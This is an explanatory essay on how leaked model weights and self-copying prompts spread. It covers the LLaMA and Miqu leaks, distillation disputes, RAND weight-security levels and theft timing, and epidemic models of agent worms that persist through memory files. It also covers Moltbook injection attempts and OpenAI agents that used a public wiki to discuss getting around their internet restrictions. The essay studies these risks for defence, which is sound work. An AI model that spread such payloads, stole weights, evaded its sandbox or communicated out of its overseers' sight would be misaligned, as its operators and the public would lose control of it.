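A file of model weights stays the same as it spreads because computers copy it bit for bit, whereas phrases and preferences tend to weaken or change as people and models pass them on. Anyone can check a copy by computing its *hash*, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if a single bit had changed. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the forum of Korea's PyTorch users, describes a members-only site for sharing openly released models through BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. On 30 November 2026, the site's catalogue listed 33 models totalling about 936 gigabytes, and every one matched the original on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models.

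Copying is also very cheap compared with training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone who stole such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. A developer whose weights leak can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it can't delete copies on strangers' hard drives, and the weights can spread again from a single surviving copy.

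A weights file does nothing until somebody decides to run, alter or share it, except when a worm runs an open-weight model on a machine it has taken over. People prefer to copy models that work well or that do what other models refuse to do, so the file's features still affect how often it is copied. Weights are therefore active replicators in Dawkins's sense, although they rely on their hosts for everything.

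Some of these people prefer models that don't refuse requests. In 23 of the 33 models catalogued in *LibreAGI*, somebody has removed the trained tendency to refuse. The site also gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left, so its rules favour rare models over popular ones. So far the site has mostly served as a backup, since all the original repositories were still online on 1 December.

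### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The news site CyberScoop reports that several torrents soon offered the model, and that one user asked Meta to add a torrent link to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

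Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, so the file probably came from someone with approved access rather than from a break-in. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta also sent takedown requests. In one, it alleged that a user's GitHub copy was copyright infringement or unauthorised use, and that copy went offline. The head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the weights. Takedown requests can keep a file off the big websites, but a torrent has no central host to take down. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that models like LLaMA would always be available to bad actors once they were public (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

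Altered versions appeared within days. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked memo in which a Google researcher listed the main developments:

| Days after the leak | Development |
|---|---|
| 9 | A programmer runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, though too slowly to be practical |
| 10 | Stanford releases Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and another project allows such training within hours on one consumer graphics card |
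| 15 | A compressed version runs at a practical speed on a MacBook |
| 22 | GPT4All starts collecting models of this kind in one place |
| 25 | The company Cerebras releases models trained from scratch, which need nothing from LLaMA |

The memo also lists Vicuna, another version of LLaMA, which cost $300 to train. The memo dates it 19 March, but Vicuna's own announcement is dated 30 March. In a chart that Willison reproduces, GPT-4 graded the answers of the 13-billion-weight versions at 68% for LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca and 92% for Vicuna, with ChatGPT at 100%. The memo's author thought this grading method was suspect but agreed that Vicuna was a real improvement.

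The leak does not explain all of this activity. University researchers were eligible for official access, so Alpaca and Vicuna might well have appeared without it. The leak made more difference to hobbyists, who could now try things without applying for access. LoRA also helped them, because it trains a small add-on that they could share without sharing Meta's file. But an add-on for LLaMA is useless without LLaMA, so each one people shared gave others another reason to find a copy of the original.

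A model called Miqu leaked in a similar way, appearing on 4chan in January 2024. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a *quantised* version of an older Mistral model, which stored each weight with less precision to save space. According to The Decoder, Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, and in most early tests it equalled or beat Mistral's best open model. The leaked file carried a watermark, which can help a company recognise its model but doesn't stop anyone from copying it. RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the best of its time.

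Both developers had already given the file to outsiders. A company that does this depends on the security and goodwill of everyone who receives it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who have a model's weights can *fine-tune* it (train it a little further on new data), quantise it, attach an add-on or merge it with another model. Hugging Face records many of the resulting relationships between models, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used them to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. These models were public, but people copy and alter leaked weights in the same ways.

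One of the trees starts with a model from IBM's Granite series and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

The researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is the short description that lists a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They found that models from the same family had considerably more similar metadata than random pairs, and that the similarity declined with distance in the tree. When traits changed between parent and child, they usually changed in a consistent direction:

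| Trait | How often or how much it changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs | From commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones |
| Task | In 23% of pairs | From basic processing of text or speech, through generating and translating, to classification |
| Languages | Far fewer in fine-tuned models | Towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long in the child | Towards automatically generated text |

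Some of the licence changes probably break the original terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. People who fine-tuned Gemma most often replaced this licence with one of two standard licences that have no such conditions. In a recent example from *LibreAGI*, the site lists four quantised models under a permissive licence, although their original pages say that the base model's licence applies.

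The oddest result is that siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would not produce this. Suppose fine-tuning changes a trait with probability *m*, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if both kept the trait or both changed it, which happens with probability (1 − *m*)² + *m*². This is higher than 1 − *m* only if *m* is more than one half, so most children must have changed in the same way.

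Licences change too rarely to explain the result alone. If *m* were 15% in every family, parent and child would match 85% of the time and siblings about 75%. Other parts of the metadata must matter more, and some of the effect may come from how the metadata is recorded. For instance, a fine-tuned model and its siblings all carry a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks.

Metadata also contains only what people wrote about a model or what their software filled in. A child model with a new licence and a two-line description may behave almost exactly like its parent. The study is therefore good evidence of how people modify and relabel models, but it doesn't measure how abilities or dangerous behaviour pass from one generation to the next.

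#### Descent without much evidence of selection

These models clearly meet Lewontin's conditions of variation and inheritance. It is less clear whether their inherited differences affect how many descendants they have. Some models have many more than others, but Laufer and colleagues did not test which traits were responsible. The licence trend they found could occur without selection. If uploaders keep replacing strict licences with loose ones, loose licences become more common even when strictly and loosely licensed models are equally popular.

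An old objection to treating memes as replicators, that people change too much of what they pass on, also applies to model weights to some extent. A developer who wants a medical model can usually get one by fine-tuning an existing model on medical questions, without relying on random changes. Developers can also start new lineages by training models from scratch, as Cerebras did. LLaMA's descendants had to compete with models whose weights were unrelated to theirs.

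The comparison with replicators works best when people copy a finished file without changing it. It explains why a leak is permanent and why a model that people find useful ends up on many machines, whatever its developer wants. It is much less helpful for predicting what the next version will be like, because that depends on what people are trying to build.

### Distillation, or copying without the file

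Someone who cannot get a model's weights can still imitate its answers. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. This doesn't copy the weights, so the developer needs a model of their own and the computing power to train it. The student learns mainly from the behaviour that the developer's questions bring out, but it can also pick up hidden traits through subliminal learning.

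Vicuna was an early example of a model derived from two others. Its developers started with the weights of Meta's LLaMA and trained them on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted online, so Vicuna picked up much of ChatGPT's conversational style.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so per-account limits would probably have done little to stop them. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method, which leading companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry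 practice begins.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies consider this the core of the companies' development strategy. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

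The accusations establish less about how much distillation contributed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the published figures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much text a company collected, but measuring how much that text contributed to a model would require training the same model without it.

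A model improved by distillation can also be copied exactly. The agencies say that Alibaba used distillation to improve its Qwen models, whose weights are often public, and 30 of the 33 models in the BitTorrent catalogue belong to the Qwen family. If the agencies are right, some abilities that Alibaba obtained from the answers of American companies' models now spread through exact copies of Qwen weights.

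### Keeping the weights in

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways in which attackers might get at a model's weights. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Meant to withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
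| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets people work with a model without being able to copy it eases this conflict, because far fewer people then need the file itself.

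#### How long would a theft take?

Weights are much larger than most secrets, which gives defenders an advantage. If the hardware limits how fast data can leave, the minimum time for a theft is the file size divided by the permitted rate. A 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second. A thief who used the whole allowance would block all normal traffic and attract attention, while using only a tenth of it would extend the theft to about 231 days.

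The same limit restricts what the company can do with the model. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second allows 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. A service with millions of users would need far more, but if the company raised the limit a thousandfold, the theft would take only 33 minutes. This probably explains why the experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

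The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit central. It would keep the weights in isolated "enclaves", each within a single building, with a physical cap on outgoing data that still holds if every other defence fails. To stay under the cap, a company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or summarise results before they leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. Defenders should base that calculation on the smallest version worth stealing, since people are willing to use a compressed model, as they did with Miqu.

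It also doesn't protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a developer's techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on.

#### What laboratories have in place

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard, but it describes a goal for 2028 or 2029, not what their companies do today. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in the available hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose memory protection depends partly on a separate processor. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

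It is hard to tell from outside how close the companies are, because the levels they reach are not public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common. Any laboratory where this happens does not fully meet even RAND's benchmark for SL2.

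### Would a leak still matter?

The Google memo argued in 2023 that tight control over models was illusory, because anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a freely available one. The argument has become stronger since then. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China's open-weight models are narrowing the country's gap with the United States. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that is already public. A leak of a model no better than those on Hugging Face would embarrass its developer and cost it some money, but would add little to what people can already do.

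This reasoning doesn't extend to models that are more capable than any public one. A thief would get abilities that nobody else outside the company had, without paying for the training, and could use them without monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about laboratories close to automating their own research. A lead of a few months could be very valuable to such a laboratory, and they assume that a state might spend up to $1 billion on stealing its model. The laboratory would use its best model mostly for internal work, so a strict limit on outgoing data would also be less disruptive than it would be for a public chatbot.

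A theft of that kind would probably be very different from the LLaMA leak. LLaMA spread partly because its smaller versions could run on a laptop, whereas a model of several terabytes needs hardware that few people have. A state that stole one would also have good reason not to share it. The harm would then come from a single copy, and takedown requests would not reduce it.

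## When does copying turn into an epidemic?

A self-copying prompt or a mind virus usually matters only if it keeps reaching new hosts, whereas a stolen model can do harm as a single copy. Epidemiologists work out whether this kind of spread can happen from the reproduction number *R*, the average number of new hosts that each infected host infects. If an infected host meets *k* others before it loses the payload and infects each of them with probability *p*, then *R* = *kp*. One infected host leads to an average of *R* new infections at the first hop, *R*² at the second and *R*³ at the third, so sustained growth is possible only if *R* is above 1.

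Outbreaks still occur when *R* is below 1, but they stay small. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemic theory to AI agents. When all hosts are alike, its formula for the average outbreak size reduces to 1/(1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.8, that is five hosts, including the first.

### A worked example

In the virus-chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 88% of infected agents saved the payload in SOUL.md. Those agents passed it on 55% of the time, and the rest passed it on 17% of the time. The average is 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, so *p* is about 0.50, and an infected agent must meet more than two others for the number of infections to grow. The experiments did not measure how many others an agent would meet in practice. If it meets five, *R* is about 2.5.

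Even then, an outbreak can die out by luck. Let *q* be the probability that the line of infections starting from one host eventually ends. For that to happen, each of the host's *k* contacts must either escape infection, with probability 1 − *p*, or become infected and start a line that ends too, with probability *pq*. Therefore

*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)^*k*

The probability that an outbreak dies out is the smallest value of *q* that satisfies this equation. With *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.50 it is about 4%, mostly because the first host has a 3% chance of infecting none of its five contacts. Outbreaks die out by chance much more often near the threshold. If each infected host contacts two others and infects each with probability 0.6, *R* is 1.2 and 44% of outbreaks die out.

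Immunity lowers *R*. If a share *v* of hosts is immune, only 1 − *v* of contacts can lead to infection, and growth stops once *v* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the value without immunity. For an *R* of 2.5 the threshold is 60%, so an operator who gave that share of agents an effective warning would also protect the others, because the payload would reach too few susceptible hosts to grow.

These results assume that *p* stays constant, that agents meet at random and that all hosts are alike. The last assumption is false here, because agents with the payload in SOUL.md are much more contagious than the others. Treating the two groups separately leaves *R* at 2.5 but raises the chance of extinction from 4% to about 8%, since an outbreak may begin with one of the less contagious agents.

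The calculation also assumes that each contact carries an independent chance of transmission. Vaid's experiments on cheating cast doubt on this. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%, but three raised it only to 68%. If each example had acted independently, three would have raised it to about 89%. Repeated exposure evidently has less effect on some agents or on some problems.

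The choice of model can decide whether a payload grows at all. The table uses the overall success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for AgentWorm as rough values of *p*:

| Model | *p* | *R* with two contacts | *R* with five contacts | Immunity needed with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 74% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 64% |
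| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues also assume five contacts, and their published *R* of 4.2 is for the most susceptible model. With two contacts, the same attack would die out among Kimi agents.

#### How often outbreaks start

A payload also needs a first host. How often agents misbehave on their own is a poor guide to how readily they copy others. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 ordinary tasks, and they took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the same agents a record of unfinished work that ended just before a prohibited action and told them only to continue. This time 40% to 95% carried out the action, 5 to 45 percentage points more than when the researchers asked for it directly.

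Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough decisions. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of starting the behaviour at each decision, there is a 63% chance that it will start at least once in a million independent decisions. However, the experiment covers only one handover, so it does not test whether the second agent would pass the behaviour to a third.

### Recovery

The number of contacts *k* depends on how long a host stays infected. In the *Agent Smith* simulation (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), agents lost the infectious image when newer images pushed it out of their albums. *Agent Smith* uses *γ* for the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, and *β* for the chance that an infected agent infects its partner when asking a question. On average, an agent asks questions in half the rounds and stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds, so *R* = *β*/(2*γ*). The image dies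 out if *β* is no more than 2*γ*.

If *R* is above 1, the infection settles at a steady level, with a share 1 − 1/*R* of the agents infected. The share that must be immune to prevent an epidemic is also 1 − 1/*R*, because the image can't newly infect an agent that already has it, just as it can't infect an immune one. While the infection is still spreading, a large population is little safer than a small one. With perfect transmission and no recovery, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

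Zhang and colleagues ran a similar model of 40,000 OpenClaw agents with five contacts each. When infected agents had a 5% chance of recovering in each cycle, the infected share of the population settled at 95% to 97%. With a 50% chance of recovery it settled at 37% to 58%, and with only one contact per agent the worm died out. These are projections from laboratory success rates. The infected agents in the experiments never removed the payload themselves, so recovery would depend on their owners or on other software.

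### Why a failing chain can belong to a growing outbreak

An early version of the AgentWorm paper reported that 91% of hops succeeded when agents wrote the payload out in messages. At that rate, a chain of five hops survives 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the time, and three of the five chains in the experiment did reach the end. The current version reports a lower figure for messages:

| Route | Success per hop | Chance of surviving five hops |
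|---|---|---|
| Direct message | 74% | 22% |
| Website | 86% | 47% |
| Add-on | 96% | 82% |

The message version can cause an epidemic even though most of its chains fail, because each infected agent can infect several others. In the worked example, with *p* at 0.50, a single line of descent has only a 3% chance of surviving five hops. But if every infected agent meets five others, it infects 2.5 of them on average, so the expected number of new infections at the fifth hop is 2.5⁵, or about 100.

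A chain experiment therefore measures *p* and how it changes with distance from the source, but it cannot measure *R* because the researchers decide how many partners each agent meets.

### How much copying error can a payload survive?

So far *R* has included every infection, whichever version of the text the new host received. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much copying error a self-copying molecule could tolerate before selection could no longer preserve its sequence. This limit, now called the *error threshold*, also applies to text that changes as hosts retell it.

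Let *Q* be the share of new infections that receive the original content intact. An intact copy produces *RQ* further intact copies on average, so their number can grow only if *RQ* is above 1. With *R* at 2.5, more than 40% of new infections must be intact. If a payload has 20 sentences and hosts preserve each with probability 0.99, *Q* is 82% and the original multiplies. If the probability is 0.95, *Q* falls to 36%, *RQ* is about 0.9 and the original eventually disappears. Longer payloads need more accurate copying, which is one reason a payload might contain an instruction to copy it word for word.

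Altered copies may also spread and compete with the original. If their reproduction number is *R*′, the original can keep a lasting share of the infections only if *RQ* is greater than *R*′. When changes ruin a payload, *R*′ is close to zero and the original can persist despite many errors. If altered copies spread just as well, *R*′ equals *R*, and they will eventually replace the original at any steady error rate unless some errors happen to restore it.

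The ideologies in the virus chain resemble the second case. Their infection rates held steady while the American or pro-AI content faded, so the content had passed its error threshold but the infection had not. By contrast, nearly all surviving copies of the file-deletion payload were identical to the original, which is expected if most changes made it less contagious. The comparison with Eigen's theory is more an analogy than a measurement, because the theory assumes a fixed error rate and agents do not alter text at random.

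### Hubs, clusters and one-way links

Real hosts don't come into contact at random. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemic models to computer viruses by representing computers as a network with one-way links. A virus persisted in their model only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of security failures in AI trading systems.

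Two years later, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reported that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below this threshold. The successful ones spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict, which the paper attributes to people exchanging software locally. In a small circle, an infected host soon meets mostly hosts that already have the virus. Cheating also spread less in clustered networks in Vaid's experiment with 256 agents, reaching 26% compared with 34% in randomly linked networks, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

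Hubs make it easier for a payload to spread. In a network of 100 agents where 95 have 3 contacts and 5 have 43, the average is five contacts, but the five hubs account for 43% of connections. An infection is therefore much more likely to reach a hub than a typical agent, and the hub then passes it to many others. A payload in this network needs to infect only about 5% of contacts to grow, compared with 20% if every agent had five contacts.

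Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, used hubs to explain how computer viruses could persist for months while infecting very few machines. In data on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, typical lifetimes ranged from six to fourteen months, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of a new virus. The viruses that lasted infected perhaps one in 1,000 machines. In a uniform network, this combination would require every successful virus to spread at almost exactly the threshold rate.

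In a *scale-free* network, where a few members have vastly more links than the average, the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows. Even a weak virus can then survive around these hubs, though it infects very few machines elsewhere. Suppose machines have six links on average and the virus crosses each link at one-twentieth of the rate at which people cure machines. The virus would die out in a uniform network, but in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model of a scale-free network it persists on about 0.25% of machines. Real networks are finite, so they still have a small threshold.

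Hubs also change which hosts need immunity. In simulations that the same researchers describe in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, protecting hosts at random failed unless it covered nearly all of them, while protecting roughly the best-connected 16% was enough. In the imaginary network of 100 agents, with *p* at 0.50, random protection would have to cover about 90 agents, but protecting only the five hubs would bring *R* below 1.

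Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has hubs as well. *MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 of its agents over 30 days and found that some had far more connections than others, though the data did not fit the standard scale-free formula well. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the hubs mostly interact with less connected agents and that the network contains tight communities. The hubs could carry a payload to many otherwise isolated agents, while the communities might slow its spread.

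*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that agents in another sample averaged 4.2 connections. This is close to the five contacts assumed above, but a connection on a social network does not mean that one agent would act on another's text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated Moltbook, none of their purely textual payloads made a second hop, so having four or five connections would not have spread them further.

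### Many agents, one model

Agents that run the same model are vulnerable in much the same way as a field planted with a single crop variety. A fungus that overcomes one plant's defences can overcome them all. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* found that 12 of the 15 academic trading systems it examined used GPT-4-family models, and that an attack on a shared model can work against every agent built on it.

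A variety of models limits spread much as partial immunity does. If only 30% of agents run a susceptible model and the others resist the payload completely, random mixing reduces an *R* of 2.5 to 0.75. But companies may connect agents of the same kind mainly to each other. If 80% of a susceptible agent's contacts run the same model, *R* is 2.0 and the payload can spread within that group. For such cases, Wu and colleagues tabulate how many agents of each type an infected agent of each type is expected to infect, then calculate a single *R* from the table.

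The comparison with crops has limits. Agents with the same model can have different instructions, tasks and permissions, all of which affected infection in the experiments. Different models can also share a weakness, since payloads bred on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash. A uniform population is safer than a mixed one if its model resists the payload, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Uniformity therefore makes a given payload likely to spread either very widely or hardly at all.

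### What nobody has measured

Researchers have measured *p* in laboratories, for particular payloads and models, and have mapped who replies to whom on Moltbook, but nobody has measured *R* on a live network of agents. To do that, they would need to know how many susceptible agents an infected one reaches before somebody cleans it up, and how often those agents become infectious. Wu and colleagues list contact rates, recovery rates and *R* as quantities that still need experiments on instrumented groups of agents.

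The share of hosts already immune is also unknown, as are the mix of models in live networks, how often agents with the same model meet, and how accurately agents copy payloads amid ordinary traffic. The *R* values of 2.5 and 4.2 both depend on an assumed five contacts. If there were only one effective contact, neither payload could sustain an epidemic.

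## What has been seen outside planned experiments?

Nobody has measured *R* on a live network, so evidence of spread outside the laboratory has to come from individual incidents. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a prompt or idea passing through several AI agents in a row outside a planned test. There have been many attempts, however, and some agents have acted on what they read.

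An attempt is easy to recognise when the text openly asks its readers to pass it on. A single infection is also fairly easy to recognise if the reader's copy is public. Spread over several hops is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that a later agent got the text from an earlier agent's copy and not from the original author. If a hundred agents repost a message, they may form a chain, or they may all have read the same account. One way to tell is to check whether the reposts continue after that account stops posting, since a chain can continue without it.

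### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said his own OpenClaw agent had built the whole site, and that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. Far fewer took part, according to Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). They collected nearly half of the posts from those first days and found that 8,827 agents had written them.

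Agents join Moltbook through an OpenClaw add-on. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the add-on's instructions have the agent add a recurring task to one of its persistent files. The agent then regularly fetches a list of steps from Moltbook's server and follows them, usually by checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. AgentWorm also relied on agents accepting outside instructions into a persistent file. But Moltbook's instructions came from one website instead of passing from agent to agent, and a person had to verify each account.

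#### How much of the activity did people steer?

Moltbook quickly became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and published manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how many of these agents people were directing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the mean. Li classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

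Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group and 54.8% into the human-influenced group, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could test the method when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after a security breach and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as expected if people were closely involved.

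The 15.3% is probably too low an estimate of the share of agents that acted on their own. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfectly regular schedule but posts on only one visit in five, at random. Its ratio would be √(1 − 0.2), or about 0.89, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody told it what to do. Li also cites evidence of human involvement that doesn't depend on timing. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that a flaw let people post directly as any agent.

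It is hard to tell from public posts whether a text replicated, because a person who pastes one text into many accounts leaves much the same record as a spreading payload. According to another study that Li cites, about a third of the messages on Moltbook were duplicates of popular templates. This could look like agents infecting one another, but Li also found that four closely coordinated accounts had written 32% of all comments.

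#### Where the 2.6% comes from

In their report, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 prompt injections among 19,802 Moltbook posts made between 28 and 31 January 2026. This is the source of the commonly cited figure that 2.6% of Moltbook posts carry hidden instructions, which Li credits to the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. One account made 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates.

The example that Riegler and Gautam print contains instructions to upvote the post and follow an account, but none to copy anything, so most of the 506 posts may not have been self-replicating. The 2.6% measures attempts to manipulate agents during the site's first few days, not how many agents obeyed.

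The share of posts with language that might lead an agent to act depends heavily on how such language is defined. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) searched 39,026 posts using a list of words and patterns and found such language in 18.4% of them. A list like this will also pick up harmless how-to advice.

#### Looking for chains in the archive

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for payloads that include a request to be passed on. They started with an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for a cryptocurrency token, which halved the total. They then used keywords to narrow the rest to about 35,000 candidates. A language model classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. That is roughly one in 350 of the posts left after the spam was removed.

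The researchers then looked for copies of these attempts using shared links, unusual names and phrases, and overall similarity between posts. One account or a small group had written most of the posts in each of the several clusters that at first looked like successful spread. When these accounts stopped posting, new posts soon stopped appearing.

The most prominent attempt was an invitation to a community called m/askmoltys. It told agents to post there, attach the full invitation to everything they posted later and save this rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably all run by the same person, produced the great majority of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions and so were infected, but their posts ended when the seven accounts went quiet, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had infected another agent. If they had been infecting others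 at any substantial rate, at least a few more rounds of copying should have followed.

Crustafarianism, a religion with crustacean symbols, was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others continued briefly after that agent slowed down. The religion also had an installer that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with its own text, much like the script that spread on the researchers' imitation of Moltbook. However, other agents wrote fewer than ten posts with the installation instructions. People had also heard of the religion, and some may have signed up their agents after reading about it, so this activity is weak evidence that agents converted one another.

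Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was likely no successful mind virus on Moltbook. Their search was brief and relied on explicit wording, so it could have missed a payload that spread by subtler persuasion. It also covered only public posts, so it would have missed, for example, an agent passing on a saved payload by email.

A post on Moltbook can get many agents to act after a single hop, so a lack of readers doesn't explain the failures. The Decoder describes a test in which the security company Zenity Labs published posts on the live site that linked to a website it controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent installations had visited that website. The researchers deliberately stopped at that harmless visit, so they didn't test whether agents would copy the posts.

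### Messages on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on messages that AI agents had left on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. People had made only about 20 edits to it in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) counts roughly 18,000 posts, about 17,000 on DseWiki and the rest on other sites. The agents used more than 3,700 names, though one agent could have used several. Some identified themselves as OpenAI's, which the company later confirmed, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

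The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they left answers and links for one another. (Ars Technica describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability, but the answers they exchanged fit web research better.) Some messages also discussed ways around the restrictions on their internet access. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, lists the main events:

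| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents start making backup copies of pages |
| 22 June | Activity stops, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down |
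| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

Most of this was communication rather than replication, because an agent that reads an answer and uses it hasn't copied the message. The wiki kept each page available to every agent, so a single page could help thousands of them without any of them passing it on.

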